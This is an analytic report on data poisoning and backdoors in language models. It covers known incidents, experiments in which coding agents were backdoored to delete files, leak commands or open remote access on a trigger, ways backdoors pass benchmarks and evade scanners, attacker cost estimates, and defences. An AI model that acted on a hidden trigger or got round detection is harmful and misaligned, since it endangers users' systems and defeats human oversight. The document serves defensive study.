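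According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, researchers at ReversingLabs, another security company, later found models on the site whose files gave an outsider control of the user's computer. In March 2026, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reported a similar file disguised as a version of the Chinese model Qwen2. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days. The file was only 10.2 kilobytes, whereas even a model with half a billion parameters normally takes up hundreds of megabytes. It contained no model, so this was not a case of data poisoning.

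The closest case to a poisoned model on a public repository is PoisonGPT, which researchers altered to give false information and uploaded as a demonstration. AISLE notes that it looked just like the real model. The other altered models described earlier, such as Paxton-Fear's, were also experiments. Semgrep has said that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open-source model, and that still fits the record.

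### The survey that found poisoning everywhere

One widely quoted figure suggests that poisoning is common. In September 2025, IO, which sells compliance software, announced that 26 per cent of the UK and US organisations it had surveyed had suffered AI data poisoning in the past year (IO, 2025). The polling company Censuswide had questioned 3,001 cybersecurity and information security managers in July and August. Taken literally, the result means that about 780 of their organisations had been attacked.

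IO's announcement describes poisoning as hackers corrupting the data that trains AI systems. It doesn't give the wording of the question or name any victims, so it's unclear what the managers had in mind. Few of their organisations are likely to have trained a large language model, but many use smaller systems, such as spam filters and fraud detectors, which may learn from data that outsiders can influence. Some respondents may have meant attacks on these systems, while others may have counted prompt injection, tampered documents or plain bad data.

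They would also have struggled to detect poisoning in a model they had bought. *ToxScreen* (2026) points out that an outside investigator often has neither the training data nor an unpoisoned copy of the model for comparison. Yet 86 per cent of respondents felt prepared to defend against data poisoning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their confidence suggests that many were thinking of something simpler than a hidden backdoor. By contrast, a February 2026 poll of 681 specialists in Europe by the professional association ISACA found that 35 per cent of organisations could not say whether an AI-powered cyberattack had hit them. Such attacks are different from data poisoning, but they often leave more visible traces, such as phishing emails.

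There are other reasons to be cautious about the IO survey. The share of organisations using AI, machine learning or blockchain for security rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 79 per cent in 2025. A jump that large in one year suggests that the sample or the questions changed. IO also benefits commercially if companies worry about AI security. The 26 per cent figure is therefore better evidence of what security managers believe than of how often poisoning happens.

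### How much does the silence prove?

The table applies the three tests to the main cases.

| Case | Intent to alter models | Text entered training | Deployed model changed through training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | Yes | Unknown | No evidence |
| r/poisonai and the rabies story | Yes, as satire | Unknown | No; the answer came from live search |
| Pravda network | Probable | Archived by Common Crawl; use in training unconfirmed | No evidence |
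| RT article | No evidence | Almost certainly | Recited from its opening; wider effect untested |
| Chinese state media | Probably not | Yes | Probably |
| Malware on Hugging Face | No; aimed at users' computers | No | No |
| Attacks reported to IO | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

How reassuring this record is depends on whether anyone would have noticed a poisoned model. Suppose that, before looking at the record, someone puts the probability that a certain production model has been poisoned at *p*. Let *d* be the chance that the public would know by now if it had. Assuming no false alarms, the probability after hearing nothing is:

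*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If *p* is 10 per cent and *d* is 90 per cent, silence lowers the probability to about 1 per cent. If *d* is only 5 per cent, the probability barely moves, to 9.5 per cent. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

An attack that made a popular model worse for everyone would have a high *d*, because millions of users would notice. A general political slant would be harder to spot, but researchers regularly look for one. A backdoor with a secret trigger could have a very low *d*, because outsiders wouldn't know what to test for and a vendor that found it might fix it quietly.

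The lack of known damage is somewhat better evidence, since an attacker has to use a backdoor to benefit from it. If a coding agent ran a command that contacted a criminal's server, its logs could contain the command and the address. Even then, the victim might blame prompt injection or an ordinary break-in and never examine the model.

Attackers have also had little time to act on recent findings. Souly and colleagues published their 250-document result in October 2025. An attacker who learned of it then would have had to publish the poison, wait for a crawl, a training run and a release, and then use the backdoor, all in little more than a year. Someone who only wanted a chatbot to repeat a false story could do it much faster through live search. The rabies hoax reached DuckDuckGo's answers that way in less than three weeks.

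## How much harm could a poisoned model do?

The harm a poisoned model can do depends mostly on how an organisation uses it. The same backdoor might put a misleading sentence in one company's letters and let a criminal into another company's servers.

### What determines the damage

For a single deploying organisation, a rough formula for the loss is:

loss = *n* × *s* × *u* × *c* × *t* + *R*

Here *n* is the number of times the trigger appears each day, *s* is the attack success rate, *u* is the share of bad outputs that nobody catches in time, and *c* is the average cost of each uncaught output. *t* is the number of days before someone finds the fault, and *R* is the cost of repair.

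Suppose the model used by Organisation A, the insurance broker, leaves out an exclusion when it summarises one insurer's policies. Staff summarise five of these policies a day, the model omits the exclusion half the time, and readers miss four omissions in five. If each missed omission costs $400, A loses $800 per working day. That comes to $200,000 over a year of 250 working days, but only $16,000 if someone notices after 20 days. (All of these figures are invented.)

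The formula suits small, similar losses but works badly for an agent, because the organisation may lose everything the agent can reach in a single successful attack, and finding the fault the next day may be too late. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists planning, tool use, commands, stored memory and data theft among the things a backdoor can affect.

The total harm also depends on how many organisations share the model. Banerjee imagines a 2028 in which AI writes about 95 per cent of new code at leading US technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers, who used to break into systems one at a time, see an opportunity in the coding agents that all of those companies use. A shared fault is in some ways worse for a company than a private one, since its suppliers may fail at the same time and every customer of the model will be looking for a replacement. But more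 users also mean more chances for someone to notice the fault, unless the trigger is so narrow that hardly any of them encounter it.

### False medical answers

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues tested a kind of poisoning that could injure people. They started with the Pile, a public training dataset, and chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, they used GPT-3.5 to write convincing misinformation and substituted it for 0.5 or 1 per cent of the relevant text in one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered data gave more false answers about the targeted topics and more harmful answers about other medical subjects.

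When the researchers reduced the poison to 0.001 per cent of the training tokens, more than 7 per cent of the answers still contained false information. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, give the increase in harmful answers at that level as 4.8 per cent. If both figures come from the same test, an increase of 4.8 percentage points would mean that the clean model gave harmful answers about 2 per cent of the time and the poison roughly tripled the rate. A relative increase of 4.8 per cent would mean that the clean model's rate was already nearly as high as the poisoned model's. The figures apply to the small models that the researchers trained, which probably make more medical mistakes than a current commercial model.

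Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They didn't carry it out. The estimate covers generating the articles but not getting them into a training set. NYU Langone, the hospital system where team member Eric Oermann works, says an attacker could hide fake articles in a web page's code, where readers would not see them but a crawler might collect them.

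The estimate also assumes that the attack needs the same share of the training data however large the dataset is. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor needs a near-constant number of documents, but no clean text contradicted their trigger. Accurate articles on the same subject do contradict false medical claims, so the false claims' share of the data may well matter more.

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. These benchmarks mostly consist of exam questions from across medicine, and probably few of those questions touched on the falsified claims. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports a similar result from editing a model directly instead of poisoning its training data. Changing 1.1 per cent of the model's parameters planted false biomedical facts, and the model performed as well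 as before on other biomedical tasks. A hospital that compared models by benchmark scores would have no reason to reject either kind of altered model.

### Harmful text that a person may catch

A false answer does no damage until someone acts on it. A doctor may recognise a wrong dose, and a broker may remember that a policy excludes flooding. However, reviewers are likely to mistake a planted error for an ordinary one. Artsi and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, wrote discharge summaries for 100 emergency-department visits. Only 33 per cent were free of errors, and 47 per cent left out something clinically relevant. A clinician who noticed such an omission would correct it and have no reason to suspect sabotage.

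Slanted recommendations are even harder to catch, because each one may seem reasonable to a reader and the pattern shows only when someone compares many of them.

Insecure code can do damage long after a model writes it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes TrojanPuzzle, an attack that plants examples in code repositories so that a coding assistant suggests a vulnerable pattern for particular programming tasks. If neither a reviewer nor an automated scanner finds the flaw, it goes into the product and stays there even after the company replaces the model.

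### Agents that run hostile commands

An agent may act before anyone has read its output. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested the threat to coding agents that Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft described on 12 November 2026. Three people worked on both studies.

They used two open-weight models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on ordinary hardware. They fine-tuned each on about 2,400 recordings of a larger model solving coding tasks, and added poisoned recordings in which the agent came across a trigger in a tool's output and then took a harmful action. Each poisoned recording had a clean counterpart without the trigger, so that the model would learn to take the harmful action only when the trigger was present.

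The researchers inserted the trigger into five popular open-source projects that were not in the training data, then gave the agents harmless tasks in those projects. The table shows the share of runs in which the attack succeeded.

| Harmful action | 4 billion parameters, 600 poisoned recordings | 4 billion, 1,200 recordings | 9 billion, 600 recordings | 9 billion, 1,200 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
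| Delete the project's files | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Send the user's later commands to the attacker | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Let the attacker control the computer remotely | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

These are large shares of the training data. With the clean counterparts counted in the total, 600 poisoned recordings make up about 17 per cent and 1,200 make up 25 per cent. With about 240 poisoned recordings or fewer, the second action never succeeded in the unfamiliar projects. Boisvert and colleagues succeeded with as few as 200 poisoned samples, but they tested their agents on the same kinds of task as in training. An attacker who doesn't know which projects a victim works on would probably need more.

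The poisoned recordings also had to include reasoning in which the model noted the trigger. Without this reasoning, the success rate for the second action fell from 94.8 to 1.0 per cent in the smaller model and from 84.1 per cent to zero in the larger one. A person reading the agent's reasoning could therefore notice the attack, although perhaps only after the command had run.

Fine-tuning made both models worse at coding, which might have put users off. Syros and colleagues then briefly trained both models with reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks, and report that this recovered most or all of the loss while leaving the backdoor intact. The smaller model did recover on a test of terminal tasks, where its score fell from 31.0 to 24.1 per cent and then rose to 35.6. But the larger model's score on a test of real software problems fell from 54.3 to 47.4 per cent and ended at 47.3.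 It came close to its original score only when the researchers left out tasks that ran out of time, which a user would count as failures. The clean models had no extra reinforcement learning, so the comparison favours the poisoned ones.

The researchers made the recordings for the poison in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the backdoor also worked in other software. In the smaller model, the second action succeeded 97 per cent of the time in Claude Code, 74 per cent in a program called Pi, and 37 per cent in OpenAI's Codex, averaged over the test projects. The researchers could also restrict the backdoor to one program by making it depend on a tool that only that program offered. It then worked 63 per cent of the time in the smaller model and 95 per cent in the larger, but never when the tool was missing. A company that tested such a model in different software from what its staff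 use would not find the backdoor.

These experiments gave the attacker full control over the fine-tuning, used small models, and left out cases where a person steps in while the agent works. They show what could happen to someone who downloads a doctored model, but not that an outsider could do the same to a leading vendor's agent.

Prompt injection can cause the same actions, and the medical review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes it as often the more pressing risk for agents already in use. But an injected instruction must appear in the text the agent reads, where a filter might recognise it. A backdoor needs only its trigger to appear there, and the trigger can look harmless.

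### What repair involves

A vendor that discovers poison can go back to a version of the model from before the poison entered, if it has one. It may then need to repeat only the later stages of training if the poison was in the post-training data, but poison in the pretraining data could mean repeating pretraining, the largest stage. Every model built on the same pretraining run would then need replacing. Before retraining, the vendor would have to find and remove the poisoned documents, or the new model would learn from them again.

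Training against the bad behaviour is cheaper, but in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment it weakened the backdoor without removing it. Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for backdoors in open-weight models but can't remove them. According to AI News, the main option for a flagged model is therefore to discard it.

A deploying organisation can't do any of this to a model it rents. It can restrict what the model may do, review its past output, and switch to another model. Switching is quick for an office chatbot but slower for a product built around one model, because the organisation has to repeat its fine-tuning and testing. The replacement should come from a different pretraining run, since a newer version from the same vendor may carry the same poison.

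Reviewing past outputs could take longest. If the trigger is a known phrase and the organisation has kept its records, it can search for the phrase. AISLE points out that a backdoor can instead respond to a general concept, spread across many small cues, which leaves no single string to search for. The organisation would then have to check a sample. If one output in 10,000 is bad, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains at least one is:

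1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.095, or 9.5 per cent

Ordinary tampered software is easier to trace than a poisoned model. In November 2026, two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework, a package for building agents, contained code that stole credentials for Microsoft's cloud and GitHub's automation service (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*). No poisoned model was involved, but a backdoored coding agent could do similar damage. Users could check whether they had installed version 1.26.1 or 1.26.2, whereas a vendor that found a backdoor might not know which of its models had it. In either case, replacing the software or model doesn't recover credentials already stolen.

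### The worst plausible outcomes for A, B and C

For Organisation A, the worst plausible outcome is that bad advice slowly accumulates. The model might leave out exclusions or favour one insurer. The trigger could be the insurer's name, which staff type every day, so the attacker would not have to enter it. Staff would read each letter but not compare it with the full policy. A might discover the fault only when insurers began to refuse claims, perhaps years later, and would then have to compensate customers and recheck its old letters. Researchers have planted brand preferences and false facts in small models, but results are mixed on whether these survive later training. Nobody has shown an outsider doing this to a commercial chatbot, and any estimate of A's losses would be a guess.

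Organisation B, which sells software to letting agents, could pass the same mistake on to all of its customers. Suppose someone posts a false rule about notice periods on a housing forum and B trains its model on those posts. If 400 letting agencies each sent two notices a month based on the rule, they would send 4,800 flawed notices in six months. Tenants and landlords could bring claims against the agencies, and the agencies could bring claims against B. Fine-tuning can plant both simple backdoors and false facts, but it is unknown how many forum posts it would take to plant a false legal rule.

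Organisation C, the payments company, could suffer the greatest losses, and suffer them fastest. One of its coding agents might open a public software library, read a trigger in the documentation, and send the company's cloud credentials to an attacker. The attacker could then log in, copy customers' payment records and alter the code that moves money. Experiments by Syros, Boisvert, Hu and their colleagues support the first part of this chain, though only in small models.

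The rest is inference, and the harm depends more on C's own systems than on the model. If the stolen credentials give access only to a test system with invented customers, the attacker gets very little. If they give access to the live payment system, C could lose money and customer data within minutes, before anyone has read the agent's log. Deleted files would matter less, because C would notice at once and could restore them from a backup.

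## What can detect poisoning or limit its effects?

No known defence catches every poisoned document or finds every backdoor. An organisation can still limit the damage by restricting what a model can do, and this works even if nobody suspects a backdoor. Defences applied earlier can stop a backdoor from forming, but only people who train the model or hold its files can use most of them.

### Records of where data came from

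A vendor that knows the source of each document can drop a bad source and work out which models trained on it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend keeping this information, called provenance, in a signed ledger that people can add to but not edit. They also recommend that anyone who changes a dataset digitally sign the new version, which makes it harder for an insider to alter the data unnoticed.

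A cryptographic hash, or checksum, is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. If a dataset's publisher lists a hash beside each web address, anyone who downloads the data can recompute the hashes and discard whatever doesn't match. This defeats an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces its content, but it also discards pages that their owners have innocently updated. For Wikipedia, where well-timed edits could poison up to 6.5 per cent of the content, the agencies suggest taking snapshots in random order or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them.

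However, a hash shows only that data hasn't changed since the hash was computed. Crawled web pages have no trusted original, so a page poisoned before the crawl would pass the check. The agencies advise organisations not to use web-crawled data they can't check, but a vendor training a large language model has little else to use. They also suggest trusting only material that appears on many different websites. That would make poisoning harder, but it would discard accurate information that few sites carry, and a network like Pravda, with 150 sites, could still meet the requirement.

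### Giving less weight to text from strangers

Developers can also choose how much of each source to use. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and using less anonymous web text. Graf and colleagues propose three measures aimed at comments:

- Remove user comments when extracting text from a page, or put them through filters of their own.
- Use fewer pages that let people post without an account.
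- Compare each page with an older copy and treat newly added comments as riskier.

If a developer kept only one in ten of the pages with open comment forms, an attacker would have to post ten times as many comments to have the same effect. Website owners can also make poisoning harder by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people can post. WordPress runs 85 per cent of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could reach most of those pages.

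Nobody has measured how well these measures work against a real attack. They would also exclude some useful text from training, such as practical advice in replies, and would not affect poisoned text on a website the attacker owns.

### Why a filter has to catch nearly everything

Suppose a training set of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones. A filter catches all 250 but also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the clean documents. The number it flags is:

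250 + 0.001 × 999,999,750 ≈ 1,000,250

Only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than four years of full-time work to check them all, and might not recognise the poison. The developer could instead delete every flagged document unread, which would remove only 0.1 per cent of the data. False alarms are therefore tolerable in this example, and the harder problem is the poison that a filter misses.

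In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor and 250 succeeded. A filter that caught 60 per cent of 250 documents would leave 100 and might stop the attack. But the attacker can plant more documents, and to leave no more than 100 out of *n*, the filter must catch at least 1 − 100/*n* of them.

| Poisoned documents that reach the filter | Share the filter must catch |
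|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 2,500 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% |

Because so few poisoned documents are enough to compromise a model, Hu and colleagues conclude that filters must catch almost all of them.

Several hundred random tokens in a row are easy to spot, but poison written as ordinary prose has few features that a filter can detect. Documents from one attacker also tend to resemble each other, so a filter that misses one may miss most of them.

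Filters have done badly even when poison was common. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for unusual text, and a language model that judged the quality of each example, on 5,040 clean mathematics examples mixed with 100 poisoned ones. Most configurations caught no poison. The best missed most of the poisoned examples and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 is perfect. (F1 combines recall, the share of poisoned items that are caught, with precision, the share of flagged items that are poisoned.) Poisoned examples made up about 2 per cent of the data, a far larger share than 250 documents in a billion. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, also found that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

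In May 2025, the security agencies suggested adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues later showed that extra clean data gives little protection against a backdoor with a distinctive trigger, and Clarke and colleagues then found that it can strengthen such a backdoor.

### Rewriting the training text

One defence is to have a language model reword every training example, in the hope of removing triggers and harmful content without first having to identify the poisoned examples. Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested this on fine-tuning data in *Be Kind, Rewrite*. For each example, their software finds the three most similar texts in a collection of harmless ones. It then gives the example and these texts to a rewriting model, with an instruction to remove anything malicious. The harmless texts show the model what a safe version might look like.

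Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that the harmless texts help, using Bayes' theorem:

odds of harmless output with the texts = [*P*(texts | harmless) / *P*(texts | malicious)] × odds without them

If the texts are more likely to accompany harmless material than malicious material, the fraction is greater than 1 and the odds improve. The proof assumes this condition and does not quantify how safe the output becomes.

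The experiments applied five published backdoor attacks to four open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each attack made the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. Half of the 800 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over all attacks and models, counting one answer per triggered prompt. The times are for one attack on the largest model and include training and testing.

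| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with harmless texts | Rewords examples, guided by similar safe ones | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting without them | Rewords examples with the safety instruction alone | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| Plain paraphrasing | Rewords examples with no safety instruction | 41.0% | 6.4 minutes |
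| CROW | Changes the fine-tuning method to disrupt backdoors | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen | Replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

Rewriting with harmless texts more than halved the attacks' success rate, but they still worked almost a third of the time, ranging from 16.5 per cent in one model to 44.6 per cent in another. Rewriting did not appear to harm the models. Their average scores on seven standard benchmarks were no lower after training on a rewritten version of a clean dataset.

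The method also reduced the effect of poison that had no trigger. When 2 per cent of 5,000 examples encouraged compliance with harmful requests, the largest model's compliance rate rose from 2 to 72 per cent. Rewriting with harmless texts lowered this to 33 per cent, while with plain paraphrasing it was 73 per cent.

All of this poison was openly harmful, and the rewriter's instructions included a warning to expect an attack. A false rule about a file path or a notice period looks harmless, so a rewriter might keep it and only improve the wording. Graf and colleagues found that about two-thirds of their brand claims survived rewriting. Organisation B, which fine-tunes a model on housing forums, could afford to rewrite its data but would have to check that the rewriter hadn't introduced legal errors.

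Halloran and Bhatt did not test pretraining data. At the speed they report, rewriting a billion texts of similar length would take one graphics processor about two and a half years. A large vendor has many thousands of processors, so computing time alone need not rule out this approach for pretraining data.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Vendors test finished models for competence and red-team them, which means people try to provoke bad behaviour. These tests can expose a model that misbehaves all the time, but they will miss a backdoor unless a tester happens to supply the trigger.

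Testers have almost no chance of guessing an arbitrary trigger. If a model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token triggers is:

32,000<sup>5</sup> ≈ 3.4 × 10<sup>22</sup>

Ten million guesses would cover about one in every 3 quadrillion possible triggers. Some backdoors also respond to parts of the trigger, which improves the odds, but not enough to make blind guessing practical.

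If the trigger is ordinary text from one company's work, such as a supplier's name or a file path, that company is much more likely to enter it than the vendor's testers are. The company can also test the model on copies of its own work, which the vendor can't do. It should repeat each test, because a backdoor may activate in only some attempts. Someone must also notice the bad output, and an omission such as a missing penalty clause in a contract is easy to overlook.

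### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

A scanner from Microsoft narrows the search by getting the model to reveal its own trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe how it works:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
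2. It collects strings that keep recurring in this output.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour drastically.

The third step combines three signals. The first is a pattern in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on some tokens when processing others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt draws very little on them. The second is a fall in entropy, meaning the output becomes more predictable. The third is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate trigger is present.

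The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile phrase, and the scanner detected 36 of them (88 per cent). In the other six, it produced insecure code, and the scanner detected five. None of the clean models set off a false alarm. Thirteen is a small number, though. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 13 in a row:

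0.8<sup>13</sup> ≈ 0.055

The scanner missed five fixed-phrase backdoors. In two cases, the trigger never reached the list of recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner picked out pieces of the hostile phrase instead of the trigger.

The test conditions were favourable in other ways. The researchers planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, with the trigger in half of the examples, which gave the models ample opportunity to memorise it. A model that met 250 poisoned web pages among millions of others may have memorised much less. Those pages would also not have followed the marker for a user's message, so prompting the model with that marker might not make it reproduce them.

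The last step also needs a way to recognise bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repetitive answers and another for insecure code. To find a backdoor that makes a model drop penalty clauses, someone would have to anticipate it and write a measure for it.

The scanner was not designed for triggers that depend on context, and an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore partial triggers. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which help an owner identify copies of a model. The scanner also needs the model's files, so Organisation B could scan the open-weight model it downloaded, but Organisation A, the insurance broker, can't scan a chatbot that runs on its vendor's computers.

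### Searching for a trigger that has no fixed wording

A subject or a situation can also trigger a backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested Microsoft's approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

In one detection method, testers take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to copy the suspect model's internal signals on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because those prompts don't trigger it. Testers then run both models on a wider range of prompts and look for those on which the internal signals differ most.

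One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. By one measure, the difference between the two models was 204 standard deviations above normal on such prompts, and 3.7 on similar prompts that didn't set off the backdoor. For all eight backdoored models, the method was much better than chance at ranking prompts related to the backdoor above other prompts.

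The researchers deliberately included a few groups of test prompts that were close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A defender whose collection had none would learn less. A person must also work out what the highest-ranked prompts have in common.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning when they already knew the harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals have separated triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly in controlled tests. However, an attacker who knows about a classifier could train the backdoor to avoid it. The paper also reports that a specialised form of adversarial training, applied to a model's internal signals, made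 backdoors easier to remove without knowledge of the trigger.

### Restricting what an agent can do

Restrictions on a deployed agent can work even if nobody has found the trigger. The command that Hu and colleagues planted does nothing until a computer runs it, so software around the agent can block it first. They consider such restrictions more practical than trying to guarantee clean data, although they did not test them against their backdoors.

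One restriction is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. If Organisation C, the payments company, uses an agent to edit its website, the agent doesn't need credentials for the live payment system, and a backdoor can't make it leak credentials it has never had.

Another safeguard is a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. If the sandbox allows connections only to approved addresses, Hu and colleagues' command can't fetch the attacker's script. But the agent could still do harm inside the sandbox, such as by deleting files it is allowed to edit or writing insecure code that later goes into the product.

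A person can also approve actions before the agent takes them, but can't check every one. If C's agents ran 5,000 commands a day and each took 20 seconds to check, checking them all would take almost 28 hours. C could require approval only for a few kinds of action, such as moving money, changing access rights, or running code from the internet. The reviewer should see the exact command, because the agent's description may be misleading. One of Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents presented the malicious command as a routine installation step, and an agent that had learned from it might describe the command the same way.

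Software can screen commands too, but the four guardrail models that Boisvert and colleagues tested all failed to stop their agents from leaking data. A fixed rule, such as never running a downloaded script without approval, is easier to rely on, but it covers only the actions that someone thought to include.

### Checking what a model writes

For text, the equivalent safeguard is to check the output before anyone uses it. Alber and colleagues, who poisoned medical training data, also built a screen that compares the claims in a medical answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. Artsi and colleagues report that it caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful answers, and that 81.3 per cent of the answers it flagged were harmful. About one harmful answer in 12 therefore got through. Harmful answers are presumably rarer in ordinary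 use than in the test, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

The screen suits medicine because researchers have built large databases of medical facts. It would be less useful for detecting a preference between two brands, which is not a matter of established fact. It also can't detect omissions, because it checks only what an answer states. To catch those, Organisation A could have a program list the exclusions in each policy and confirm that every one appears in the summary.

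An organisation can also give the same task to a second model and compare the answers. The security agencies recommend combining several models, since poison may affect only some of them. The comparison helps only if the models don't share the same poison, and two vendors may well have trained on the same pages from Common Crawl. Running a second model also costs more, so it makes most sense for a small number of important decisions.

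### Logs and a replacement model

Logs help an organisation discover a backdoor sooner and find out what it affected. A useful log records the prompt, the output, any commands and the exact version of the model. If the model is used as an agent, the log should also include the web pages and files the agent read, because one of them may have contained the trigger. The organisation should keep the log where the agent can't alter it.

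The agencies advise watching for abrupt changes in a model's behaviour as a sign of an attack. That may help detect poison that affects every answer. But a backdoor could cause one bad action and then nothing more for months, which would barely change the model's average performance.

An organisation can switch models faster if it has already tested a replacement on its own tasks. B should also keep its fine-tuning data and earlier versions of its model, so it can remove suspect examples and retrain. Before switching, C would need to stop its agents and cancel their credentials, which could take minutes if it has a procedure ready.

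## How likely is it for a given organisation, and why is it hard to rank?

For most organisations, the chance that a poisoned model harms them in a given year is probably small. Nobody can say whether it is closer to one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, but a risk register requires a score. Breaking the event into steps shows which steps have evidence behind them, though the score still involves guesswork.

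### A chain of five links

For poisoning to harm an organisation, all of these things must happen:

*P*(harm) = *P*(attempt) × *P*(enough poison included) × *P*(behaviour survives) × *P*(organisation uses the model) × *P*(trigger arises and causes harm)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

| Link | Evidence | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Someone attempts it | A few open campaigns, but no measured rate | How many capable attackers would choose this method |
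| Enough poison gets into the data | 0.13% of pages tried, for comments and one set of filters | The figure for other vendors and other routes |
| The behaviour survives later training | Attack success rates from 0 to over 90%, all in small models | Whether large commercial models behave the same way |
| The organisation uses the model | Its own records | Which model an attacker would manage to poison |
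| The trigger or topic arises and causes harm | Success rates once the trigger is present | How often it comes up at work, and whether anyone stops the result |

The number of attempts has the weakest evidence. The IO survey can't supply it, because nobody knows what the respondents were counting as poisoning.

The links also depend on one another. An attacker who wanted to rob Organisation C, the payments company, would try to poison a model that C uses and pick a trigger that C's staff type every day. If the poison worked, the last two links would be close to certain. The file-path trigger that Hu and colleagues tested would suit such an attacker. In a sample of the planted commands that models produced in response to that trigger, an AI judge rated 98.5 per cent as ready to run.

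Multiplying five fractions nearly always gives a small number, so a small result is only reassuring if the calculation covers every route. Suppose Organisation B, which sells software to letting agents, puts its yearly chance of harm at 0.1 per cent through the original developer's data and 2 per cent through the forum posts it collects itself. If the two are independent, the chance of harm by at least one of them is:

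1 − (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 per cent

The forum route accounts for nearly all of it, so B would learn more by improving that estimate than by studying web crawls.

### How many pages would an attacker have to try?

An attacker who relies on comments would need to try a number of pages equal to the number of documents needed divided by the inclusion probability of 0.13 per cent. Most of those pages have no comment section. The last column assumes one comment per second.

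| Documents needed | What that number achieved | Pages to try | Comments posted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Gibberish after a trigger, before post-training; no effect on agents | 190,000 | 6,300 | Under 2 hours |
| 2,500 | A hostile command on 1.4% of prompts, counting any of 32 attempts | 1.9 million | 63,000 | About 18 hours |
| 500,000 | A hostile command on 92.7% of prompts, counting any of 32 attempts (50.9% on a single attempt) | 385 million | 12.6 million | Nearly 5 months |

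The two agent results come from different triggers, a rare string in the middle row and a file path in the last, so they don't show how success rises with the number of documents. Still, one determined spammer could carry out a prank, while the strongest agent result would take an industrial operation. Moderators or security researchers would have a good chance of noticing millions of comments that all mention the same strange command.

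These figures may still understate how much text an attacker would need. The comments that Graf and colleagues tested were about a quarter as long as the poisoned documents in the agent experiment, so matching the amount of text would take around 50 million comments. The half-million documents also made up 0.1 per cent of a training set of 100 billion tokens. If an agent backdoor needs a fixed share of the data rather than a fixed number of documents, poisoning a training set of 11 trillion tokens would take 55 million documents. No experiment has settled which applies to complex behaviour.

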